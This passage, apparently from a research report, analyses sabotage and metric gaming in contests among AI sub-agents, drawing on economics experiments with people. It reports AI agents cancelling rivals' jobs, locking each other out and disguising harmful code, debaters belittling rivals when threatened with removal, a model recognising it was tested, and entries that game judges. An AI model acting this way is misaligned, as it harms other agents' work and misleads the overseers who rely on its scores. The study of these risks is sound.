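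Harbring and Irlenbusch (2008), in *How many winners are good to have?*, tested tournaments of different sizes in an experiment with people and found that size had virtually no effect on behaviour, as the model they were testing had predicted. Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that sabotage in that experiment reduced the output of all the opponents, so no bystanders benefited. The result therefore supports the exception rather than contradicting Konrad. It leaves open whether people sabotage less in large contests when they have to attack rivals one by one, a question on which Chowdhury and Gürtler found little evidence.

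Adding contestants may protect an orchestrator from sabotage less than it protects a firm, unless the contestants share nothing that one of them can damage. An employee who hides colleagues' files has to sabotage each colleague separately, but a sub-agent that can write a script to delete one rival's login sessions from a shared database could probably delete every rival's sessions with a script of about the same length.

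### Why the ablest contestant becomes the target

With three or more contestants, a saboteur has to choose whom to attack. Suppose chances of winning are proportional to ability, and A has an ability of 3 while B and C have 1 each. C wins 20% of the time. Removing B would raise that to 25%, and removing A would raise it to 50%. When there is only one prize, C has to beat everybody to win it, so weakening B helps C little while A is still likely to finish ahead of both.

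*Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments* (Chen, 2003) found that more able members of an organisation face more attacks. *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation* (Münster, 2007) showed that such attacks even out the contestants' chances of promotion. If one contestant is ahead, the others can redirect some of their sabotage towards it without extra effort, and they do so until its lead is gone.

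One of Münster's examples has two able contestants and a third, C, whose costs are up to 2.5 times as high. The table gives numbers for the extreme case, where C's costs are 2.5 times as high. An able contestant's cost is half the square of its effort plus half the square of its total sabotage. Each point of a contestant's own result is worth 1 to it.

| | A (able) | B (able) | C (less able) |
|---|---|---|---|
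| Effort | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Total sabotage of others | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Points lost to sabotage | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Expected result | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A and B direct all their sabotage at each other and C splits its own between them, so no one attacks C. Each wins a third of the time. If C's costs were even higher, A and B would have some advantage over C, but a smaller one than without sabotage.

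Contestants all have the same chance of winning only if luck matters enough, each unit of sabotage does the same damage, and the effort sabotage takes depends on the total amount, not on how the saboteur divides it among victims. In Chen's model, the damage from one attack depends on how many others the victim has already suffered. Chances can then be unequal, and the contestant with the highest expected output isn't always the main victim, but the ablest contestant still doesn't necessarily have the best chance of winning.

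Münster showed that contestants who are easier to harm win less often, even if they are just as good at the work. One Cursor user reported that an agent ended up in the main project folder. Such an agent may be easier for the others to harm, and the contest would then partly select for agents that started up correctly.

Knockout rounds don't remove the incentive to sabotage either. A semi-finalist has only one immediate rival, but it has a better chance of winning the final against a weak opponent, so it has a reason to sabotage the stronger side in the other semi-final. This could matter if agents revise their work between rounds, but it can't happen if a judge only ranks finished attempts that nobody can alter.

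All of this assumes that contestants know which of them is strongest, as colleagues in the same office often do. A sub-agent in a separate worktree may know nothing about its rivals. If the sub-agents are all copies of one model, they also start out equally able, so none stands out until the work is under way.

### Why a leader may hold back

When contestants can see one another's progress, an early lead can be a disadvantage. *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments* (Gürtler and Münster, 2010) studies three players competing over two rounds. In each round, a player can move one step forward for free and can also push one rival a step back at a small cost. Everyone sees the positions after the first round, and whoever is ahead after the second wins the prize.

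Suppose all three players start level and only player 1 moves forward in the first round. In the second round all three move forward, and players 2 and 3 both push player 1 back. Player 1 finishes with 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 steps and the other two with 1 each, so player 1 is certain to lose. The players foresee this, so nobody moves in the first round, even though moving is free. In the second round each player moves one step forward and is pushed back one step by a rival, so all three finish where they started. Without sabotage they would have moved six steps in total.

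The danger of sabotage depends on the size of the lead. If the leader is three steps ahead, its rivals don't try to catch it because they can't. The first victim isn't always the most able player. If two players start one step ahead of the third, both may attack the third in the first round to eliminate it.

Gürtler and Münster acknowledge that the game has another equilibrium, in which everybody works in the first round. An equilibrium is a set of choices that no player would want to change alone. This one exists because the players can coordinate their later attacks in several ways, some of which hurt the leader less. Gürtler and Münster consider it less plausible, since the player in front is the obvious one to attack. Their model therefore shows that leaders can have a good reason to hold back, but not that they always will.

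Suppose five sub-agents post interim test scores to a shared log. If they expect attacks on whoever is ahead, each has a reason to post a mediocre score and hold back its real fix until the last moment. An orchestrator reading the log might conclude that the task was hard or the model was weak, and stop the contest early. Hiding the standings would remove the reason to delay, as long as the agents couldn't learn them another way.

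### What an organiser loses by keeping only the best

In the earlier example of five attempts at the logout repair, B's interference cut A's score from 9 passing runs to 3. The total for all five fell 24%, from 25 to 19, but the best score fell 44%, from 9 to 5. If B had instead cut D's score from 3 to 0, the best score would still have been 9.

When each employee does part of a firm's work, the firm loses whatever sabotage destroys, no matter whose work it was. An orchestrator running best-of-N keeps only one attempt, so sabotage harms it only when the target is the best attempt, but that harm can be large. When there is a single prize, contestants aim their attacks at the best attempt. Chowdhury and Gürtler make a similar point about patent races and innovation contests, where most of the benefit to society comes from the strongest entrants.

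The problem is worse when the contestants are copies of one model. Their attempts differ mainly by luck, and best-of-N is useful because it picks out the luckiest. Contestants that can follow each other's progress would have the most reason to sabotage the best attempt, which is the one the orchestrator is trying to find.

How much the orchestrator can recover depends on what the saboteur damaged. If B corrupted only A's test data, A's repair is still good, and retesting it on clean data would show that. But the orchestrator must have kept the losing attempts and have some reason to look at them again. If B damaged the repair itself, or made A give up early, there may be no good repair to recover.

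An orchestrator may also use the contest to choose a model or prompt for later jobs. Equal chances of winning are then a problem even if this job turns out well, because in the example with A, B and C, the orchestrator would choose the less able C one time in three. Huang and colleagues likewise found that when the winner takes everything, sabotage can make the best contestant hard to identify.

Sabotage does less harm when the effort it discourages is worthless. If contestants are working to flatter the judge, for example, an organiser may even gain when a rival exposes them. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a similar case, in which employees spend their time lobbying the boss for a promotion.

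### When to expect sabotage

On these models, an orchestrator should expect sabotage when:

- selection or reward depends on rank, and the sub-agents behave as though winning mattered
- a contestant can reach a rival's files, test data or computing budget, or can mislead the judge about a rival's work
- taking a point from a rival is cheap compared with gaining one, for instance because the contestant has tokens left and little more to improve
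- there are only two or three contestants, or one act can harm all the rivals together
- the results are close, and contestants can see who is ahead

It should expect little or none when:

- each contestant has to meet a fixed standard and any number of them can pass
- the contestants share nothing that one of them could damage, and none can influence how the judge sees another
- even the first step costs more than it could gain, because it is difficult or likely to bring disqualification, or because training has made the model unwilling
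- there are many contestants, and a saboteur would have to attack them one at a time
- one contestant is too far ahead to catch
- a rival's success would also complete the contestant's own task

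## Evidence of sabotage among people and AI agents

Economists have tested several of these predictions on people, mostly students playing for small sums. The evidence on AI agents is newer and comes from debates, a shared server and simulated workplaces. None of these settings had an orchestrator that gave several sub-agents the same task and kept the best result, so they provide only indirect evidence about internal tournaments.

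### Sabotage and the prize spread

In theory, a wider gap between the prizes should increase both effort and sabotage. Harbring and Irlenbusch tested this with 336 students in Bonn and Erfurt (*Sabotage in Tournaments*, 2009; results published in *Management Science*, 2011). The students played 30 rounds in groups of four, one as the employer and three as workers. The employer chose the total pay and how unequally to divide it. With the smaller of two wage bills, the choices ranged from paying every worker 100 to paying the winner 228 and each loser 36.

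Each worker then picked a level of effort, which raised their own output, and a level of sabotage, which lowered the output of each of the other two workers by one point per unit. Both cost money, and each unit cost more than the last. The computer added a random number between −60 and 60 to each worker's output, and the highest total won.

Because luck ranged over 120 points, an extra point was worth the prize spread divided by 120, whether it came from effort or from sabotage. The table shows what workers who cared only about money would have chosen. Under a fixed wage, they would have chosen neither effort nor sabotage, so the observed figures show the increase over what workers did under a fixed wage.

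| Prize spread | Effort, predicted | Effort, observed | Sabotage, predicted | Sabotage, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 14 | 7.1 | 4 | 4.4 |
| 96 | 28 | 13.4 | 8 | 5.3 |
| 144 | 42 | 17.6 | 12 | 6.4 |
| 192 | 56 | 20.9 | 16 | 8.2 |

Effort and sabotage both rose with the prize spread, as Lazear had predicted, but more slowly than his formula implies. Effort fell further short of the prediction than sabotage did, which reduced the employer's gain. At the widest spread, a worker's extra effort was worth about 21 points, but extra sabotage by the two rivals took away about 16. The net gain was roughly 5 points per worker, compared with the 24 the theory predicts, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no gain.

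When everybody's pay rose, workers put in about nine more units of effort but did not cut back on sabotage. Harbring and Irlenbusch suggest that extra effort both rewarded a generous employer and helped the worker to win, whereas giving up sabotage would have rewarded the employer but lowered the worker's chance of winning.

The wording of the instructions may also affect sabotage. The basic instructions called the choices only "number A" and "number B". When another version called them work and sabotage, and called the players employer and employees, average sabotage fell from 9.5 to 7.1, a drop of borderline statistical significance. It fell further, to 4.4, when all four players could message one another. Average output more than doubled, from 15.4 to 34.7, because many groups settled on high, equal wages in return for hard work. These benefits had disappeared by the last round, when the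 players had no future rounds to consider. Sub-agents that meet only once would have no future rounds to consider either.

### Sabotage for rank alone

With the neutral instructions, the workers chose 5.7 units of sabotage on average even when everyone earned the same fixed wage. Sabotage cost them little, but it could not earn them anything. *The Dark Side of Competition for Status* (Charness, Masclet and Villeval, 2013), published in *Management Science* in 2014, examined whether people sabotage one another just to rank higher.

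The study's 585 students, in Rennes and Lyon, spent ten two-minute periods turning numbers into letters. Each period paid 10 units, worth one euro, regardless of output, and students could read magazines instead of working. They were in groups of three that changed every period. Some received no information about the others, while some saw how their output ranked against that of their two co-workers. In another version, students who had seen the ranking could pay half a unit to remove one point from a co-worker's score.

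About 35% of the students in this version bought sabotage at least once. In sessions where the screen also showed a gold medal for the best worker and a donkey hat for the worst, 51% did. The rates in any one period were much lower, at 7% and 14% respectively, but students who bought sabotage gave up between a fifth and a quarter of that period's wage.

The students mostly sabotaged the co-worker ranked just above them, or one with the same score. People who just enjoyed doing damage would have had no reason to choose these targets. Some of the sabotage looks like revenge, though, because students bought more after being sabotaged themselves. They did this even though they couldn't know who had sabotaged them and were by then in a new group. Blurring the scores by up to two points made little difference, and half the students still bought sabotage at some point.

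The possibility of sabotage lowered scores more than the sabotage itself did. Students who saw no ranking solved 23.2 problems per period, and those who saw one solved 28.8. When sabotage was possible, they solved only 25.5, and sabotage then reduced the average score to 25.1. Of the 3.8 points lost relative to the ordinary ranking, about 3.3 were lost because students solved fewer problems. The share of periods in which a student solved nothing rose from 0.6% to 8.2%.

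It isn't clear that sub-agents would be discouraged in this way. A sub-agent that doesn't expect sabotage would work as before, and its orchestrator would lose only what a saboteur destroyed. If a sub-agent does expect sabotage, it might use tokens to guard its files, which would also leave fewer for the task.

Charness and colleagues let another set of students buy points for themselves at the same price. Such a point helps against both rivals, so the theory predicts more demand for it than for sabotage. Students did buy about twice as many when there were no medals and hats, 0.85 per period against 0.41, but the difference disappeared when there were.

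Like a sub-agent, a student on a flat wage earns nothing for coming first. The closest test on AI models is Pungalia and colleagues' scoreboard game, but its models had no real rival whose work they could damage.

### A cheaper foul in judo

A change in the rules of judo shows what happens when sabotage is punished less severely. *Sabotage in Tournaments* (Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter, 2012) compared 1,422 fights from the 2007 and 2009 world championships. Judo referees penalise minor offences, such as bending back an opponent's finger to break a grip or fighting too defensively, with a shido. Until the end of 2008, a fighter's first shido gave the opponent the lowest of judo's four scores. From 2009, a first shido was only a warning.

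The average number of penalties per fighter rose from 0.46 to 0.99, and the share of fighters with no penalties fell from 66% to 42%. The average had been falling before the change, so a general trend towards dirtier fighting doesn't explain the rise. Fighters also committed more fouls against highly ranked opponents, and lower-ranked fighters committed slightly more fouls than others.

Reducing the first penalty to a warning also raised the share of fighters with two or more penalties from 10% to 30%, although the punishment for two penalties stayed the same. Balafoutas and colleagues suggest that fighters used the unpunished first foul as soon as they were in trouble, which left more of the fight in which to commit another. The first penalty came after 107 seconds on average, down from 139. Repeated interference might rise in a similar way if an orchestrator only warned a sub-agent after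 its first interference.

Changes in the fighters' behavior may not explain the whole increase. Referees may have become more willing to give a penalty that had no consequences, and the reform also abolished the lowest score, so attacks that used to earn it now earned nothing. Some of the offences, such as stepping out of the fighting area, are closer to stalling than to damage. Still, the size and timing of the change are hard to explain if fighters ignored how fouls were punished.

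Researchers often study sabotage in sport because a rulebook defines fouls and referees record them. In an office, saboteurs hide what they do, and firms rarely keep records of it. Withholding useful information from a colleague can also look like forgetfulness or being busy. Even a researcher who knew about every such act would struggle to measure how hard people were working or how much the sabotage harmed them.

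Chowdhury and Gürtler found almost no field studies of sabotage outside sport. In an early exception, the economists Drago and Garvey surveyed Australian employees and found that workers helped one another less when promotion incentives were strong. But refusing to help is a mild form of sabotage at most, and the survey relied on workers' opinions of how helpful their colleagues were. The other field evidence is mainly anecdotal, such as a Microsoft engineer's remark that colleagues would "openly sabotage other people's efforts" when the company graded employees against each other.

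AI agents should be easier to study than people, because an experimenter can record every command an agent runs, repeat a contest hundreds of times and change one rule at a time.

### Debates in which the loser faces removal

*The Hunger Game Debate* (September 2025) put AI agents under pressure to win. Four leading models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, answered the same question over several rounds and could read everything the others had written. Their prompt described the debate as a zero-sum game with one winner, in which the loser would receive nothing and "will be removed from the platform". It also included an instruction to put the task first. For comparison, the same models debated the same questions without the threat.

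A separate model rated every answer from 0 to 4 for flattery, inflammatory language, puffery (boasting that nobody can check) and belittling of opponents. The over-competition score is the average of these four ratings. The researchers also tested a fair judge, which scored each proposal after every round and suggested improvements.

| Task, four debaters | No threat | Threat | Threat and fair judge |
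|---|---|---|---|
| Factual search | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Research proposals | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

The threat affected proposals and essays much more than answers to factual questions, which are right or wrong regardless of boasting. In the essays, the rating for belittling opponents rose from 0.14 to 1.17 and the rating for puffery from 0.50 to 1.80, while the factuality score fell from 0.50 to 0.26.

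The fair judge calmed the debaters in all three tasks but did not always improve their work. Accuracy on factual search was 24% without the threat, 20% with it, and 10% with both the threat and the judge. According to the researchers, the judge's comments made the debaters converge too early and discouraged the speculative guesses that hard searches need. An orchestrator that adds such a judge to keep its sub-agents civil could therefore get worse answers.

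This evidence doesn't show that the debaters sabotaged each other. The score measures rhetoric, and insulting a rival doesn't make the rival's answer worse. The ratings also don't separate false criticism, which could count as sabotage, from true criticism made rudely. The debaters had no access to one another's files or tools. Some did mark rivals down to save themselves when voting on whom to eliminate, which comes closer to sabotage.

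The experiment also doesn't show what caused the change in tone. The prompt combined a contest, a single winner and a punishment, and the researchers never varied the size of the punishment. Models might have written the same way if the prompt had only told them to win.

Debates among ten models produced somewhat lower scores than debates among four, for example 0.92 instead of 1.18 for the essays. This is consistent with Konrad's argument about small numbers, but the difference may also come from the six added models, some of which were milder debaters. Konrad's argument also hardly applies to boasting, because a boast works against all rivals at once.

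### Copies of one model with incompatible instructions

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which agents damaged each other's work, although it offered them no prize. Three copies of the same model each had their own computer, and a fourth computer held a Python program. Anthropic told each copy to rewrite that program in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. They had four hours per episode, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model it tested.

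The copies soon noticed that somebody was undoing their changes and assumed it was deliberate. They began to stop each other's programs and lock each other out of the shared computer, while protecting their own versions. Some disguised what they were doing, for instance by giving a harmful program an innocent name. So sabotage may be hard to spot in an AI agent's commands, even though the commands are easy to record.

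Anthropic sorted the conflicts by how they ended: one copy shut the others out by force, all but one gave up, every copy accepted a truce, or time ran out first. Most episodes with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or were unresolved when time ran out, while 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. The Mythos 5 copies explained their instructions to each other, removed their harmful code and asked for a person to decide, or occasionally agreed to settle the conflict with a contest.

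The 98% figure for truces is less reassuring than it seems, because it covers only how episodes ended and not what happened before that. In some of the Mythos 5 episodes, one copy locked the others out before it changed course and restored their access. Anthropic noted that its Mythos models often succeeded in taking forceful steps before they agreed to a truce, and that more capable models can take such steps faster.

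This experiment had no ranking, no judge, and no reward for the copy whose version survived. But each copy could carry out its instruction only if the other two failed, as is true of a sub-agent that must get its own repair merged. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents will attack one another's work when their goals are incompatible. The agents did so even though they were copies of one model, whereas the students in Rennes and Lyon were less inclined to sabotage people from their own school.

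It is weaker evidence about tournaments. The copies started fighting partly because they mistook a colleague with different orders for an attacker. Contestants who know they are in a contest have less reason to make that mistake, and might either behave better or see interference as part of the game. Another difference is that a truce was the best available outcome here, whereas a tournament organiser who wants five serious attempts gains nothing if the contestants agree to stop competing.

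Anthropic's game-building experiment is a rough comparison. Its agents shared a code repository and a common goal, and Anthropic described many clashing and abandoned changes but no sabotage. This suggests that conflicting goals, rather than the shared code, started the fighting in the other experiment, though the two experiments differed in many other ways.

### Agents rewarded for a rival's failure

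The experiment in *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) is the closest of these to an internal tournament, because it gave agents both a prize and a means of damaging a rival's work, and varied how they were scored. The debates lacked the means of damage, and Anthropic's shared server lacked the prize.

Two copies of a model each prepared a software release in a simulation. Each had to get its own release through a series of automated jobs by the twelfth round, and both depended on the same limited pool of machines. Written instructions assigned each agent one release. The software, however, let either agent cancel or restart the other's jobs, which could cut the other's score from 100 to 0. The reward followed this formula:

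reward = (1 − λ) × own score + λ × (50 + (own score − rival's score) / 2)

When λ is 0, an agent's reward depends only on its own result, and when λ is 1, it depends only on the difference between its result and its rival's. Suppose an agent is going to miss the deadline and score 0, while its rival is heading for 100. If λ is 1, the agent's reward will be 50 − 50 = 0, but it can raise its reward to 50 by cancelling the rival's job, which brings both scores to 0. If λ is 0, the agent gets 0 whether or not it cancels the job.

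Kanchi also varied the agents' prompts. Only some prompts listed the rival's jobs among the possible actions, and only some stated what interfering would achieve, but the tools for interfering were always available. The table gives the number of runs, out of 52, in which an agent interfered.

| Interference in the prompt | Reward based on | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
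| Not listed | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Listed | Own result | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Listed | Difference | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Listed, effect stated | Own result | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Listed, effect stated | Difference | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The last two rows are the most direct evidence here that relative scoring can cause sabotage among AI agents. The task, tools and list of actions stayed the same, but when the basis of the reward changed, the number of runs in which Sonnet 4.5 interfered rose from 3 to all 52. The agents' written reasoning fits this. In 88% of the cases of interference in this simulation, the agent mentioned the reward formula or its standing relative to the rival, and in about half it worked through the arithmetic.

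The rows with no interference are harder to interpret. Kanchi concludes that the way a prompt presents an action matters more than whether the software permits it. But an orchestrator may not be able to prevent interference just by leaving it out of the prompt. The Anthropic agents were given no list of possible actions and still found ways to attack each other, and in an earlier trial of Kanchi's second simulation, one GLM-5 run in ten included interference that the prompt had not listed. The highest figures probably overstate what agents would do unprompted, because a prompt that names an action and describes its benefit comes close to recommending it.

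Kanchi also strengthened the temptation to sabotage by starting one agent behind. That agent could still have met the deadline with a perfect strategy, but it never did in 1,247 runs. Interference was almost its only way to a better reward, so the experiment can't show whether agents would sabotage a rival they had a fair chance of beating.

The second simulation partly addresses that. Two agents each had a security incident to resolve and took turns using a scarce resource, with enough time for both to finish. Sonnet 4.5 still interfered in 27 of 40 runs, and in 15 of those the rival missed a deadline it could have met. DeepSeek V3.2 interfered in 24 runs, and the rival missed such a deadline in 14 of them. GLM-5 interfered in 3, and the rival missed none.

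The newer models Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 did not interfere in any of 100 runs across the two simulations. In the version of the incident task that stated the effect of interfering, neither model interfered in ten runs, while Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each interfered in nine out of ten. In one run, Sonnet 5.5 described sabotage as "a tempting shortcut" and rejected it because it would hurt the other participant. Most refusals cited harm or fairness, and only about 28% mentioned that the work belonged to somebody else.

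These results are encouraging, but the samples are small. Ten runs without interference are compatible with a true interference rate of up to about 26%. Opus 5.5 also showed signs of recognising that it was being tested, so it might act differently in real work. A model that refuses because it sees harm to another participant may not refuse when the harm is less obvious, for example when clearing a shared database also deletes a rival's test users.

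### What a direct test would need

Kanchi's agents had separate jobs, and nobody chose between their results. The main comparison used only the two extremes of λ, although the formula allows values in between. At λ = 0.5, ruining a rival's successful release would add 25 to an agent's reward, and completing its own would add 75. Runs at several intermediate values would show whether sabotage rises gradually with the incentive, as it did among the students, or appears suddenly once the incentive reaches a certain level.

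Changing the selection rule could matter as much as changing the prize. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) simulated peer review and found that sabotage reduced the value of the accepted work by 1.5% under one acceptance rule and by 13.5% under another. The simulation used numerical agents, not language models, so its results help estimate how much damage sabotage does but not how often a language model would choose it.

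A direct test could use the logout repair. Five sub-agents would get the same brief and share a test database. In half the contests, the orchestrator would merge only the best repair. In the other half, it would accept every repair that passed at least 95 of 100 test runs. The theory predicts sabotage only when a single repair is merged. The prompts should be equally competitive in both halves so that the experimenter can separate the effect of the rule from the effect of being told to win.

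The prompts should not mention the database as a way to hurt anyone, and each contestant should have a realistic chance of winning honestly. Further contests could vary the prize, from nothing to more computing power for the next task. Others could vary how many steps it takes to damage a rival and whether one command can damage every rival.

The experiment also needs a baseline for accidental damage. Before each run, the experimenter could fill the database with login sessions that belong to no contestant, tell a single agent with no rivals to repair the test, and count the sessions it deletes.

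Such a test would have to be large. Since copies of one model tend to behave alike, the sample size should be the number of contests, not the number of contestants. Even 100 contests without sabotage would be consistent with a true rate as high as about 3%. At that rate, an orchestrator that ran 10,000 contests a week would have sabotage in about 300 of them.

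## How contestants game the metric

Giving contestants separate folders and databases would stop most sabotage but not metric gaming. High scores can also mislead when no contestant games the metric, because an orchestrator that picks the contestant with the top score tends to pick a lucky one. Economic theory and simple arithmetic explain most of these effects. The evidence from AI systems comes from competitions over search rankings, a contest that Anthropic's agents set up among themselves, and Co-Scientist, which runs an internal tournament.

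### Effort moves to what the score counts

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* that when an employer can measure and reward only some parts of a job, workers neglect the rest.

Suppose a sub-agent has 50,000 tokens to repair the logout test. It can use them to get the test to pass, or to check that its repair doesn't break the "remember me" option, which keeps users logged in between visits. The judge counts only passing runs, so every 1,000 tokens the sub-agent moves from checking to the test may raise its score and won't lower it. If it acts only to win, it will do no checking at all. Counting the runs more accurately wouldn't help, because the score still wouldn't reflect damage to the "remember me" option.

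Without a reward for passing runs, the same sub-agent might have divided its tokens sensibly, since its brief asked for a good repair. Holmstrom and Milgrom use similar reasoning to explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when it can measure output well and its workers respond strongly to bonuses. The argument is weaker if the sub-agent has enough tokens to do both jobs properly.

Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, applied the multitask model to benchmarks, the standard tests on which companies compare their AI models. They also worked out what happens when two companies race for a prize that goes to the higher score. The same math fits two sub-agents and a judge that adds up several items:

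effort = β × C⁻¹Aᵀv, where β = prize spread / (2√π)

Here v lists the weights the judge gives the items, A gives how much each activity raises each item, and C gives how burdensome each activity is. The factor 1/(2√π), about 0.28, plays the same role as g(0) in Lazear and Rosen's formula when luck follows a bell curve.

In the logout task, a contestant could repair the timing fault or add retries. The judge could count passing runs on both the ordinary server and a deliberately slow one. Repairs and retries raise the ordinary server's count equally, but only repairs raise the slow server's count. This example assumes that the difficulty of adding another unit of repair effort equals the effort already spent on the repair, and that retries are a quarter as difficult. The weights in the table keep the total luck in the score constant.

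| Weight on ordinary runs | Weight on slow-server runs | Prize spread | Effort on repair | Effort on retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.28 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.56 | 2.26 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.79 | 1.35 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.56 | 0 |

Contestants divide their effort based on the weights, and a larger prize spread makes them put in more effort overall. If only ordinary runs count, they put four times as much effort into retries as into the repair, whatever the prize spread. Doubling the spread doubles both. Multiplying all the weights by ten would change nothing, because the contestants would finish in the same order. As with sabotage, the prize spread doesn't affect a sub-agent with a fixed token budget that it can't save.

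Counting both kinds of run leads contestants to do more repair work than counting slow-server runs alone, because the repair raises both scores and the luck in them partly averages out. But it also leaves contestants a reason to add retries, so an organiser may have to choose between more real work and less gaming.

Haupt and colleagues conclude that an item deserves more weight if it matters more, if a little effort improves it, and if the test measures it precisely. In a race between two contestants, however, the best weights favour noisier items when the prize is too large for what the work is worth, because noise discourages excessive effort. The organiser also uses only one of the two contestants' results, so the other's effort is wasted, as it is in best-of-N, and each improvement counts for half as much in the formula.

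Haupt and colleagues' data come from benchmarks, not tournaments. They estimated the most efficient way to improve small models on each question in a standard collection. This was training on worked examples for half of the questions, reinforcement learning for about a third, and more of the initial training on large amounts of text for only 14%. They infer that weighting all questions equally gives companies an incentive to focus on whatever worked examples can improve, but the study doesn't show whether any company has done so.

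### High scores without gaming

Even if every contestant works honestly, the winner's score usually overstates the quality of its work. A judge scores some attempts too high and others too low, and those scored too high are more likely to win. In the table, the attempts' true quality and the judge's errors each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Attempts | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality | Average quality with a perfect judge |
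|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |

Quality and error contribute equally to the differences between scores, so on average half of a high score is quality and half is lucky error. Selection still helps, since the winner of ten attempts is on average 1.1 better in quality than an attempt picked at random. But an orchestrator that treats the score as a measure of quality alone overestimates the winner by an average of 1.1 with ten attempts and 1.8 with 100.

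In general, the real share of a high score is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Copies of one model with the same brief may differ little in quality. If the standard deviation of quality is 0.5 instead of 1, the share of the top score that reflects real quality drops from a half to a fifth. The top scorer of ten then scores 1.7 on average, but its real quality averages only 0.3.

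An orchestrator can detect this kind of overstatement by having an independent judge score the winner again. In the original example with ten attempts, the second score would average 1.1. Asking the same judge again may not help, because if it misread the change once, it may well do so again.

More attempts also make it more likely that at least one benefits from a flaw in the test. This can happen by accident, as when a repair stops the test before it reaches the check that sometimes fails. If this happens in 2% of attempts, the chance that at least one of N attempts benefits is 1 − 0.98^N, which is about 10% for five attempts and 64% for 50.

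The risk that an attempt hits the flaw can eventually outweigh the benefit of extra attempts. Suppose 30% of attempts produce a good repair, 2% hit the flaw and 68% fail. If an attempt that hits the flaw outscores every attempt that doesn't, a good repair wins only when no attempt hits the flaw and at least one succeeds. With N independent attempts, the probability of this is 0.98^N − 0.68^N.

| Attempts | Chance that at least one hits the flaw | Chance that the winner is a good repair |
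|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 30% |
| 5 | 10% | 76% |
| 8 | 15% | 81% |
| 20 | 33% | 67% |
| 50 | 64% | 36% |

Eight attempts are best in this example, and 50 are hardly better than one. The decline would be slower if flawed attempts only tied with good repairs, so that the judge sometimes picked a good one. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If copies of one model always behave alike, extra attempts neither raise the 2% nor produce more good repairs.

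A trick found by accident can also become more common if an orchestrator passes the winner's notes to later sub-agents or if training rewards the high score.

### Why a single prize favours risky entries

When only first place is rewarded, a contestant gains more from a chance at an outstanding score than from a high average. For example, suppose a cautious repair always passes 90 of 100 test runs, while a complete rewrite of the login code has a 40% chance of passing all 100 and otherwise passes none. The rewrite averages only 40 passes, but it beats the repair 40% of the time.

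If all five contestants submit the cautious repair and the judge breaks ties at random, each wins 20% of the time. A contestant that switches to the rewrite wins 40% of the time. Once all five have switched, none would gain by switching back, because a cautious repair would win only if the other four rewrites all failed, which happens 13% of the time.

If an employer used everybody's work, average output would fall from 90 to 40. But an orchestrator that keeps only the best attempt depends on variety, which bold attempts provide. At least one of the five rewrites works 92% of the time, so the orchestrator's average result rises slightly, from 90 to 92.

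Gambling on the judge's mistakes is worse for the orchestrator. A contestant might submit a poor change, worth 20 points, with a confident explanation that leads the judge to score it 100 40% of the time and 0 otherwise. The change is as likely to win as the rewrite, but if all five contestants do this, the orchestrator always gets work worth 20 points.

Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, found that when contestants can choose how much risk to take as well as how hard to work, they take too much risk and put in little effort. Lazear and Rosen's formula, in which more luck means less effort, suggests why the two go together. If the luck difference in the earlier worked example ranged from −10 to 10 instead of −5 to 5, each contestant would choose an effort of 0.5 instead of 1. Each would still win half the time while working less, so both would gain from the extra luck.

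Hvide found that giving the top prize to the most moderate result can keep risk low and effort high. In best-of-N, however, this rule would reject the exceptional attempts the orchestrator is looking for.

The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld describes the same temptation in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, which concerns contests between programs that people submit. An entrant might prefer a 10% chance of winning with 100 points, and otherwise getting nothing, to reliably scoring 90 points and placing between 10th and 20th. He adds that forecasting contests have a similar problem, because forecasters who compete for rank have a reason to misreport their beliefs to make their scores more variable, or occasionally less so.

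None of this comes from experiments on sub-agents. A sub-agent that doesn't know it has rivals has no reason to gamble. But an orchestrator that reuses winning prompts could still end up with sub-agents that gamble, because prompts with erratic results finish first more often than their average quality would predict.

### Entries that suit the judge

Gaming is easiest when a contestant knows what the judge likes apart from quality. Length is a common example, but padding would help a contestant with some judges and hurt it with others. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judge models on pairs of answers and their expanded versions. Three preferred the longer versions, with scores between +0.24 and +0.44, where 0 means no preference. Claude slightly preferred the shorter versions, at −0.12, and the older OpenAI model GPT-4o was close to neutral, at −0.04. When the shorter answer was incomplete,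 all five judges chose the longer one in 88% to 100% of cases.

Contestants can learn through training what a judge favors, without being told. *RLRF* (Mordo, Dekel and colleagues, 2025) showed this in search-ranking competitions that had no orchestrator. Over 30 rounds, five agents each edited a document of about 150 words to make it rank first for a search query. They could see the order after each round, but not the scores or how the ranking program worked.

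The researchers had copies of a model compete, then used the highest- and lowest-ranked documents to train the model to write more like the winners. The most successful agent, based on a small Mistral model, won 75% of rounds against untrained copies of itself and 60% against untrained agents based on other models. By chance it would have won 20%. An agent that had learned only which edits the ranking program preferred, without practising against rivals, won 58% and 29% respectively.

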